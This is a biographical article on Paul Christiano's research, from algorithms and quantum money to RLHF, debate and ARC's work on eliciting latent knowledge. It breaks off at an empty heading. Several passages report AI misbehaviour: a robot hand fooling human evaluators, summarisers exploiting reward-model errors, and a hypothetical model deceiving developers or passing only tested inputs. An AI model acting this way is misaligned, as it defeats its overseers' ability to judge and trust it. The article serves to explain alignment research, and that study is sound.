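# Paul Christiano: his career from theoretical computer science to the Alignment Research Center, the US AI Safety Institute and the OpenAI board

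## Career outline and early theorems: maximum flow, quantum money and logic

Paul Christiano is an American computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what their developers and users intend. He won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2008, earned a mathematics degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2012 and finished a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017 under the quantum-computing theorist Umesh Vazirani. From 2017 to 2021 he worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns which outputs people prefer and rewards the model being trained for producing them. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. In April 2024 he became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part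 of the federal standards agency NIST. He returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, and in September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI.

As an undergraduate, Christiano researched combinatorial optimization, data structures and quantum cryptography, according to the *About the Authors* page of the journal *Theory of Computing*. His first publications were unrelated to AI. In *OpenAI!*, a June 2022 blog post, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson called him one of the greatest undergraduates he had worked with in nine years at MIT. Aaronson also gave him much of the credit for bringing the intuitions of complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, into AI safety.

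### Maximum flow

The maximum flow problem is to find the most traffic a network can carry from one junction, the source, to another, the sink. The network has n junctions joined by m links, each with a fixed capacity. A flow assigns each link an amount no greater than its capacity, so that at every junction other than the source and sink, as much leaves as arrives. Many other algorithms use maximum flow as a subroutine, so a faster method speeds them up as well.

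In 1975 Shimon Even and Robert Tarjan gave a maximum flow method that takes time proportional to n^(3/2) on undirected networks with equal capacities and about as many links as junctions. For 35 years nobody found a faster method for these networks, even for approximate answers. *Electrical Flows, Laplacian Systems, and Faster Approximation of Maximum Flow* (Christiano, Kelner and colleagues, 2010) gave a faster approximate method that treats the network as an electrical circuit. Christiano was still an undergraduate. His co-authors were Jonathan Kelner and Aleksander Mądry of MIT, Daniel Spielman of Yale and Shang-Hua Teng of the University of Southern California.

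An electric current also spreads over a network and balances at every junction, but capacities do not limit it. Of all the ways to send a given amount, it uses the least energy, meaning the smallest sum over links of resistance times current squared. This makes it quick to compute, because an electrical flow is the solution of a single system of linear equations, whereas a maximum flow is the solution of a linear program with an inequality for every capacity. Solvers that were new at the time, based on earlier work by Spielman and Teng, find approximate solutions to such systems in time nearly proportional to m. The new algorithm computes a current, raises the resistance of the overloaded links, and repeats. After many rounds, it returns an average of all the currents.

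Suppose 4 units must cross two parallel links with capacities 1 and 3. At equal resistance the current splits 2 and 2, so the first link carries twice its capacity. Current divides in inverse proportion to resistance, so tripling the first link's resistance changes the split to 1 and 3, which is the maximum flow. The published rule instead sets each resistance to a weight divided by the square of the capacity (plus a small correction). With equal weights the resistances are 1 and 1/9, the currents are 0.4 and 3.6, and the second link is 20 percent over its limit. Each round multiplies a link's weight by a factor that grows with its load relative to capacity, so the second link's weight rises faster and current shifts back to the first. When the second weight is three times the first, the split is 1 and 3.

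The running time depends on the worst overload that any single current can produce. If a link once carries a hundred times its capacity, it takes on the order of a hundred rounds to bring the average back down. In general the worst overload is around the square root of m, and about √m rounds taking time m each add up to m^(3/2), no better than before. Christiano and colleagues give an example of a network with an overload this large. It has k parallel paths, each k links long, plus one direct link from source to sink, and every link has capacity 1. If all links have equal resistance, the k paths together have the same resistance as the direct link, so half the current takes the direct link. For k = 100 the network has about 10,000 links and a maximum flow of 101, and the direct link carries 50.5 units.

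In the same example, deleting the direct link removes the overload and loses only one unit of flow out of 101. The improved algorithm therefore lowers the overload limit to about m^(1/3) and permanently removes any link that exceeds it. Such a link accounts for a sizeable share of the circuit's energy, and a lemma in the paper shows that cutting a link with a share β of the energy raises the resistance of the whole network by a factor of at least 1/(1 − β). Since the total energy has a ceiling, the algorithm can make only a limited number of cuts. It now needs about m^(1/3) rounds, for a total running time near m^(4/3). A standard sampling technique then reduces the time to find a flow within a fraction ε of the maximum to m · n^(1/3) · ε^(−11/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous best, from Andrew Goldberg and Satish Rao in 1998, was m · n^(1/2) · ε^(−1).

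For a network of a million junctions, n^(1/2) is 1,000 and n^(1/3) is 100, but the new bound grows faster than the old one as the allowed error shrinks. At an error of 10 percent, with all hidden constants and logarithms set to one, the new bound is lower only for networks of more than 10^16 junctions. These are worst-case bounds, and actual running times may be very different, but the contribution was clearly the method and the improvement on n^(1/2), more than a practical program.

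Christiano and colleagues hoped their approach would eventually make it possible to approximate maximum flows in nearly linear time, which is little more than the time needed to read the network. For undirected networks, Jonah Sherman and a separate group that included Kelner reached that goal in 2013, improving on the 2010 bound. In 2022 Li Chen and colleagues showed how to compute exact maximum flows, even in directed networks, in time m^(1+o(1)), where the exponent approaches 1 as the network grows.

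### Quantum money

Around 1970, Stephen Wiesner first proposed money that physics protects from forgery, in the form of a banknote made of a serial number and n quantum bits, or qubits. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out any procedure for copying an unknown quantum state, and a forger who does not know how the bank prepared the qubits succeeds in copying the note with probability at most (3/4)^n. However, only the bank can check Wiesner's note. Public-key quantum money is money that anyone can verify but only the bank can make. Aaronson had proposed one such scheme, which he and others broke about a year later. Edward Farhi and colleagues had proposed another based on knots, but nobody could prove much about its security.

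Aaronson recalls that Christiano's course project on quantum money turned into their joint paper. *Quantum Money from Hidden Subspaces* (Aaronson and Christiano, 2012) starts from strings of n bits, which are added bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. A subspace is a set of strings closed under this addition. The bank picks a random subspace A containing 2^(n/2) of the 2^n strings, and the banknote is an equal superposition of all the strings in A. The verifier also needs the dual subspace, which consists of every string that has an even number of 1s in common with each member of A.

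Verifying a note takes two membership tests. The verifier checks that the state lies within A, applies a Fourier transform (a Hadamard gate on every qubit), checks that the result lies within the dual of A, and transforms back. Each test reveals only whether the state passes, not which string is present, so the tests leave a genuine note intact and its owner can still spend it.

In a two-qubit example, A = {00, 10} and the banknote is (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2. Strings in the dual must start with 0, so the dual is {00, 01}. The Fourier transform turns the note into (|00⟩ + |01⟩)/√2, an equal superposition over the dual, so it always passes the second test. If a forger measures the note, reads 10 and prepares copies of |10⟩, each copy passes the first test because 10 is in A. The transform spreads each copy evenly over all four strings, only two of which are in the dual, so it passes the second test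 half the time. The state (|00⟩ − |10⟩)/√2, which differs from the real note only in a sign, also passes the first test, but it always fails the second because the transform sends it to strings outside the dual. In general, the probability that a state passes both tests is its squared overlap with the true note. For a single measured string from an n-qubit note, this is 2^(−n/2), or about one in 10^15 when n is 100.

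Aaronson and Christiano's unconditional proof applies to an idealised setting in which an oracle answers the membership questions. An oracle is a black box that anyone may query, even in quantum superposition, but whose workings nobody can examine. The proof runs the same forger on two notes, for subspaces A and B that share half their strings, so the overlap between the notes is 1/2. If the forger succeeds, it ends with two copies of each note, and the overlap between the pairs is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The forger therefore has to lower the overlap by at least 1/4. Averaged over suitable pairs of subspaces, one query can lower it by at most 4 · 2^(−n/4), so the forger needs at least 2^(n/4)/16 queries. For a note of n = 200 qubits, that is about 7 × 10^13.

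This rules out perfect forgery of the hardest notes. Two further steps rule out forgers that succeed only occasionally or only on some notes. First, a form of quantum search turns a weak forger into a strong one. Second, as *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016) recounts, a forger that works on a non-negligible fraction of subspaces can be converted into one that works on any. The bank also signs each note's serial number with an ordinary digital signature, so a forger cannot create new notes from scratch.

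A real bank has no oracle, so it would have to publish a program that tests membership in A and its dual without revealing A. For this, Aaronson and Christiano proposed random polynomials in the n bits that equal zero at every string in A. For A = {00, 10}, the polynomials x₂ and x₁x₂ both qualify. The second is also zero at 01, so one polynomial may not be enough, but with somewhat more than n random ones, the common zeros are almost certainly just the members of A. The security of this version rests on a conjecture that no efficient quantum algorithm can recover A from the polynomials with even a tiny success probability of 2^(−n/2). Aaronson and Christiano found attacks for polynomials of degree 1 and 2, so they required degree 4 or more. They also suggested mixing in decoy polynomials as noise, and listed the search for attacks as the obvious open problem.

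Marta Conde Pena, Jean-Charles Faugère and Ludovic Perret published an algebraic attack on the noise-free version in 2015. *Cryptanalysis of Three Quantum Money Schemes* (2022) gives an efficient quantum algorithm for the noise-free problem. It also notes that earlier work had shown the noisy problem to be equivalent to the noise-free one for a quantum computer, so the decoys offer no protection.

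These attacks don't affect the oracle theorem, because they exploit the structure of the polynomials and a black box has no visible structure. Aaronson and Christiano had also stated their conjecture in an abstract form in case the polynomials failed. This version allows any method of hiding a subspace inside a working membership test. Mark Zhandry supplied a method in *Quantum Lightning Never Strikes the Same State Twice* (2017). He replaced the polynomials with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that two with the same behaviour become impossible to tell apart. He proved the scheme secure provided that such obfuscation, together with a standard kind of one-way function, withstands quantum attack. That is a strong assumption, but cryptographers study it for many other reasons. A physical banknote is further off, since its qubits would have to keep their state for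 as long as someone wanted to hold the money.

Christiano kept working on quantum computing for a time. The publication list on his website includes a 2018 paper with Vazirani and three others on certifying that a single quantum device produces genuine randomness.

### Truth and self-reference

According to Aaronson, Christiano worked on AI safety part-time while at Berkeley. He did some of that work at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then concentrated on mathematical questions about future AI. One question was how a system could reason about its own reasoning. In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski published a theorem that limits any such system: a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence G equivalent to "G is not true", so G would be true exactly when it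 was not.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász wrote the draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. According to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), a notice of Christiano's talk on it at Harvard that October, the idea was his and was developed at the workshops.

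The paper replaces truth with probability. A function P assigns a probability to every sentence, and the language has a symbol for P, so some sentences are about P itself. Ideally, P would describe its own values correctly, but requiring it to do so exactly recreates the liar paradox. The language contains a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) is less than 0.5". If P(G) were exactly 0.5 and P assigned certainty to that fact, P would also be certain that G is false, so P(G) would have to be 0.

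The paper's reflection principle is slightly weaker. Whenever P(φ) lies strictly between two rational numbers a and b, P must give probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) lies strictly between a and b. If P(G) were 0.3, it would lie between 0.2 and 0.4, so P would give probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is below one half. G is equivalent to that statement, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) were 0.7, P would give probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would have to be 0. Only 0.5 avoids a contradiction. P then gives probability 1 to P(G) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower interval around one half, but not to its lying on a particular side of one half. The paradox is avoided because the system can determine its own probabilities to any finite precision but not exactly.

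MIRI described the result as apparently the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable P exists but gives no way to compute it, so the result removes an objection in principle without showing how to build a system that reasons this way. Two other papers apply related ideas to games. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Christiano, Yudkowsky and others, constructs programs that read each other's source code and cooperate when they can prove that the other will cooperate too. A later paper with Benya Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor, which Christiano dates to 2017, uses "reflective oracles", black boxes that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same black box.

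### The doctoral thesis

In *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, Christiano (2017) turned to the more practical problem of learning from a crowd in which some participants lie. His running example is an online marketplace that learns from reviews which merchants to recommend. If a dishonest merchant pays for good reviews, the algorithm recommends that merchant, which meets its objective of finding well-reviewed merchants but harms honest customers. Companies defend themselves by looking for suspicious accounts and keeping their algorithms secret. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, an earlier paper on one part of the problem, Christiano (2016) compared this patchwork of defenses to cryptography before it had a theory.

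The thesis builds on online learning, in which an algorithm makes a series of decisions and suffers a loss after each. Its performance is usually measured by regret, the gap between its total loss and that of the best single rule chosen in hindsight. This total means little when some users are dishonest, because they can report any losses they like. Christiano therefore counts only the rounds that involve honest users and compares their loss with that of the best rule for them, though the algorithm is never told who they are. He proves that the honest users do nearly as well as if they had known one another from the start, pooled their data and run a standard learning algorithm. This holds even when the dishonest users are a majority, know everything about the algorithm and coordinate perfectly.

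In the simplest setting, the extra regret for each user is roughly √(kα), where α is the fraction of users who manipulate and k is the number of decisions per user. If one user in a hundred lies, then, ignoring constant factors, an honest user's extra regret is 1 over 100 decisions and 10 over 10,000, so the extra regret per decision falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The bound is of little use to someone who makes only one or two decisions. Christiano gets a better bound when the algorithm can see who is connected to whom, for instance on a social network. This bound replaces α with the fraction of honest users' connections that lead to dishonest users, which should be much smaller, so it is useful from the first decision.

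To get this guarantee, Christiano gives each rule its own learner, which sets how much the rule takes part when a particular user is active. If liars keep reporting bad results for a good rule, its learner withdraws it from rounds with those users, and their reports stop counting against it. Running a separate copy of every rule for every possible set of honest users would also work, but 50 users would require about 10^15 copies of each rule. To keep the computation manageable, the learner uses a matrix whose entries behave like probabilities that two users belong to the same group. Algorithms can optimise over such matrices efficiently, even though some of them correspond to no real assignment of users to groups.

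The bounds hold for every subset of users at once and do not depend on a definition of honesty, so the theorem that protects honest customers also serves any group who happen to share a taste. Christiano acknowledged in the thesis that his method for deciding who should deal with whom solves a large optimisation problem at every step, in time that grows faster than the square of the number of users. The bounds also limit only the damage per manipulator, so enough fake accounts can still do a great deal of harm. He suggested an entry fee, redistributed among the users, as a possible defence, and left it as an open problem.

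## Learning from human judgement: prosaic alignment and the OpenAI experiments

### Prosaic alignment

In November 2016, while a doctoral student, Christiano published the blog post *Prosaic AI alignment*. He used "prosaic" to mean AI that could match human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would build it from large neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. He put the chance of this at more than 10 percent and thought that was high enough to make prosaic AI the main subject of alignment research.

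Christiano worried that reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate, and nobody knew how to turn what people want into such a reward. He imagined an automated company that learns to maximise profit. While it is weak, its shareholders collect the profit and the law restrains it. A far more capable company could manipulate governments and other companies, and its owners would have no easy way to make it serve their interests. Developers might agree to hold such systems back, but any one of them could gain by breaking the agreement.

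Christiano argued that waiting until the systems existed would teach researchers little that they needed. If the right alignment method depended entirely on which design won, and the most likely design had a one in four chance, researchers who bet on that design today would be right a quarter of the time. Knowing the winner would therefore make their work at most four times as productive. Early work would also be useful if the problem turned out to be very easy or impossible. Researchers could solve an easy problem and move on, while developers would need to know beforehand if it was impossible, because only coordination among them could then prevent a catastrophe.

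Some researchers at MIRI, the institute where Christiano had worked on logic and self-reference, thought that prosaic alignment was probably impossible and that safety depended on first understanding intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that nobody could be confident of this, because showing that a problem has no solution means ruling out every solution anyone might ever think of, and the arguments were nowhere near rigorous enough to do that.

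Ten years later, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano called the post a good description of AI in 2026. He was right about how developers would build powerful AI. Before the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, he had suggested that a large neural network with added memory and attention might reach human level through reinforcement learning. It is still an open question whether anyone can align such systems as they grow more capable. He also criticized the post for concentrating too much on new methods and underrating scientific understanding, which he now thinks should be the large majority of alignment work. That brings him somewhat closer to MIRI, although he seems to mean understanding how trained networks behave, not a general theory of intelligence.

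### Learning from comparisons

When nobody can write down a reward for what people want, people can judge a system's behaviour and training can reinforce what they approve of. Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he recalled that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 considered it impractical. A reinforcement learner may need thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can score all of it. When he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he thought about using simulated judges for a first test, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people.

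In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used RLHF to reduce the amount of human feedback needed. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict human judgements and uses them to provide the agent's reward. Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts in its environment and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of the predicted reward. A person views pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model adjusts to fit all the choices so far, and the agent continues training with the updated version.

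The reward model scores every moment of a clip, and the scores add up to a total R. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. Totals of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference counts, as with Elo ratings in chess. The algorithm fits the model by reducing a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks the first clip, the penalty is 0.31. If the person picks the second, which the model gave a 27 percent chance, the penalty is 1.31 and the correction is larger. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73 percent to 71 and caps every prediction at 95 percent.

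They first chose tasks with a known score and hid the score from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the agent to nearly match one trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons each, the agent improved substantially on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, where short clips can be confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, not just overtaking.

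Each task in these experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people saw less than 1 percent of what the agent did. For an Atari game, the labelling cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. The objection about cost therefore did not hold, at least for tasks like these.

The method was designed for tasks that have no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the result was much less elegant.

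Flaws in the reward model could also lead to bad behaviour. In one test with simulated judges, the algorithm collected all its comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and comparisons of the agent's later behaviour would have supplied the rest.

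OpenAI described a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead fooled its human evaluators by moving between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. More comparisons would not have helped, but OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This worked because people could recognise the trick once they had a better view; when they can't recognise a trick, this kind of training rewards whatever looks right to them.

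### Summaries written for human readers

Christiano wanted to move on to language models quickly, but a 2017 prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, built a larger team to work on them, and it finished its first project in 2019. When summarising, the project's models mostly copied sentences from the text. The paid labellers liked these summaries, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team.

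Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their labellers more closely. Their models summarised Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, or about 35 words. The team started with models trained to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and collected 64,832 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons with essentially the 2017 formula, then used reinforcement learning to train the models to produce summaries with higher predicted reward.

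They subtracted a penalty from this reward to keep the model close to its starting point. The penalty is a constant, β, times the logarithm of how many times more probable a summary has become. If the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to produce a summary, the penalty is about 3β. Without it, the model could end up producing text unlike anything the reward model had learned to judge.

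People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the original authors' summaries 61 percent of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, reached 43 percent. Part of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their results by about 5 percentage points. Stiennon and colleagues also could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how well imitation would have done with equally good data.

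The team also tested the effect of optimising too strongly for predicted reward, by training models with different penalties and asking people to rate their summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, human ratings fell behind the predicted ones, and eventually the summaries got worse as the predicted reward rose. These models exploited errors in the reward model's imitation of human judgement, whereas the robot hand had exploited a weakness in human judgement itself.

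The 2022 InstructGPT paper, which Christiano co-wrote, extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released that November, in much the same way.

### Amplification and debate

People can tell a backflip from a fall or check a summary against a short post, but few could judge a long proof or a plan for running a company. Christiano had always regarded RLHF as a step towards training AI on tasks that are hard to judge, which researchers call the problem of scalable oversight. In 2018 he and his colleagues at OpenAI proposed two approaches to this problem.

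He described iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, written with Buck Shlegeris and Amodei. A person who cannot answer a hard question splits it into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current AI model and combines the answers. The model is then trained to give the combined answer in a single step. This makes it more capable, so the person can use it to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. People only have to decide how to divide questions and combine answers, and never have to check a hard answer as a whole.

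The experiment used five toy problems from computer science, with a simple program in place of the person. In one, the model received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to find where an item would end up after as many as 64 shuffles. To find an item's position after eight shuffles, the program split the problem into two questions, first where the item would be after four shuffles and then where an item in that position would be after four more. The model learned all five tasks without correct answers to the full problems, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on those answers. However, the researchers already knew how to divide all five problems. A 2021 OpenAI project that Christiano worked on tried a less well-defined task, summarising whole books by first summarising short passages and then summarising those summaries. Its summaries matched the quality of human ones for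 about 5 percent of the books.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and each is trained to win. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. A false answer may rest on thousands of steps, but the opponent needs to find only one bad step, and the judge needs to examine only that one. The paper formalises this with complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks a written argument directly can settle problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is a much larger class. PSPACE includes working out who wins many board games.

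In their experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debaters saw the whole image, argued for different digits and took turns choosing pixels to reveal. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time with six random pixels and 88.9 percent of the time with six chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. The debaters could not falsify pixels, whereas debaters who use words can invent evidence.

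Language models later made more realistic tests possible. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without help.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how well oversight works as the supervised system becomes more capable than its supervisor. At a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91 percent, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game, but only 10 percent of the time when the task was to catch a backdoor hidden in computer code. These estimates come from games and depend on how the researchers modelled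 capability, but they suggest that debate helps a weaker supervisor without eliminating the risk.

In the comments on his 2023 post, Christiano wrote that he had expected debate and methods for breaking up problems to start working with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and that he had underestimated the model size needed by about two orders of magnitude. In *Returning to ARC* he wrote that even supporters of monitoring and control typically expect these methods to fail once people relying on untrusted advice can no longer recognise malicious behaviour, even if someone points it out. In his view, nobody knows when that will be.

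### Credit and consequences

Patel (2026) wrote in the introduction to the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* that Christiano "invented" RLHF, but said at the start of the recording that Christiano "helped invent" it. The second description is more accurate, because Christiano wrote the 2017 paper with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind, as well as Tom Brown and Amodei, and Irving led the first large project on language models.

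The basic idea was also older. The preference formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Riad Akrour and colleagues learned rewards from human preferences in 2012 and 2014, and in 2012 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli published a method that compares short stretches of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues credited this work and described their contribution as scaling it up to deep neural networks and much more complex behaviour. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano called RLHF very simple, said he thought it would have happened eventually, and described his part as "mostly a case of acceleration".

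Some people in AI safety think this acceleration did harm. They argue that RLHF turned language models into profitable products, which attracted money and competitors and brought dangerous AI closer without solving the problems that would make it dangerous. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this case in reply to Christiano's 2023 post. He estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

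Christiano replied that RLHF had made little difference to profits so far, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because most people had not noticed how good language models had become. If developers had avoided RLHF, he argued, the public would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been more abrupt later. He also argued that researchers had to build the simple method before they could study its failures or try anything more ambitious. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

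Much of this disagreement is about how good ChatGPT would have been without RLHF, and the 2020 summarisation experiment lacked the comparison that might have helped answer that. Habryka later pointed to the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which an outside commentator guessed had not used RLHF. Others blamed its behaviour on poor training data. By the end of the exchange, the two men's estimates were fairly close. Christiano thought ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought eight to sixteen.

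The argument against his RLHF work that Christiano found most compelling was that the follow-up research it was meant to prepare for had mostly failed on models of GPT-3's size. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent those years on something else. This weakens his case for starting early, though not his claim that someone had to build the method eventually. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that RLHF corrects some simple failures but not most of those that worry alignment researchers.

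Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Leike took over his team. In *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session that spring, Christiano explained that he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions in alignment and did not think OpenAI was the best place to do it. He said he had always expected to return to such work, and would probably have left earlier if he had not ended up managing the alignment team after Irving left. Several other people left OpenAI at about the same time, and he was reluctant to speak for them.

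## The Alignment Research Center: can a neural network's behaviour be explained?

Christiano announced ARC in April 2021, a few months after leaving OpenAI. The nonprofit studied alignment theoretically, much as he had studied algorithms. Its researchers propose a way of training AI, then look for a plausible story in which a powerful model trained that way ends up deceiving its developers. If they find one, they revise or drop the method, even if the story is unlikely. This approach is fast and applies to models that nobody has built yet, but it may lead them to reject methods that would work in practice. ARC later added a team to test frontier models, and that team became a separate organisation, METR.

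### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's first report, which Christiano wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu in December 2021, set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating the locks and alarms. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action, and people pick a plan whose predicted footage shows the diamond in its place. A burglar can defeat this system by putting a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. The footage then looks fine, but a model that predicts it accurately may well represent the photograph and the theft somewhere in its computation.

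The natural remedy is to train an extra part of the network, a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People watch footage and write down their answers, and training rewards the reporter for matching them. Two kinds of reporter would do well. An honest one reports the model's own information about the diamond, while the other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers agree whenever people judge correctly, but if the photograph fools people in one case out of a hundred, the honest reporter scores 99 percent and the other scores 100. Removing the wrong labels makes the scores equal, so training still doesn't favour the honest reporter. The robot hand at OpenAI had also earned rewards because people misjudged what they saw.

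The report described a series of fixes and gave a counterexample to each. Experts with better instruments could label harder cases, but a reporter could learn to predict the experts instead. Training could favour simpler reporters, in the hope that looking up an answer is simpler than simulating a person. But if the model's picture of the world is different enough from ours, translating it might be more complex than simulating a person.

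In January and February 2022 ARC ran a prize contest for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's blog post, reports that ELK made sense as philosophy but that the visitor had trouble turning it into experiments on existing models.

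### The presumption of independence

ARC's next idea was to explain why a model behaves as it does. Footage normally shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of the camera. Given an explanation of that pattern, a computer could flag footage that shows a diamond for some other reason, even if people could see no difference. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. The method requires a precise definition of an explanation. Mathematical proof is too strict a standard, because hardly anything interesting about a large network can be proved.

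In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu proposed a weaker standard than proof, the heuristic argument. It makes an initial estimate by assuming that quantities are independent, then corrects it when someone points out a correlation. Suppose two features of a network, meaning two patterns it detects, each fire on 10 percent of inputs. The first estimate is that they fire together on 1 percent. Then someone notices that both fire only on French text, which makes up 20 percent of the inputs, and that each fires on half of it. Assuming independence within the French text, the new estimate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 percent. Finding another shared cause could change the estimate again, whereas a correct proof never needs revising.

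Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about prime numbers. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime, so if the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about 0.52 percent of the time. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to 1.05 percent. A similar correction for divisibility by 3 lowers it to 0.79 percent, and corrections for all the larger primes bring it to 0.69 percent. The resulting formula predicts about 8,250 such pairs below one million, and the actual number is 8,169.

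Christiano and his co-authors wanted an algorithm that could do this for any computation, including a neural network. They listed properties such an algorithm should have and left open whether one exists.

### Matching random sampling

For some years ARC had no benchmark for judging whether its estimates were good enough. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, adopted one: an estimate should be at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of computing. The matching sampling principle is their conjecture that this is always possible. For any network design, there should be an estimator that takes the network's parameters, an explanation of their structure and a tolerance ε. The estimator may use about as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of the output. With ε =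 0.01, it can take about as long as 10,000 runs and must do as well as an average over 10,000 random inputs. The explanation can be about as long as the list of parameters.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, a word that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may never assume that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and a crude analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator must output 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until it receives an explanation of why the output is always 1. The rule matters because a deceptive network could behave well on every input that anyone tests, though it seems perverse for an honest one.

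Neyman and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the detector's structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million runs.

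The explanations ARC seeks may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, provided that an algorithm can use them. This is the main difference from most interpretability research, which looks for a partial account that a person can follow. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, with a second algorithm that tracks each change to the network. If this costs as much as the training itself, the total cost doubles, which Neyman and colleagues consider a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

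### Random networks and random products

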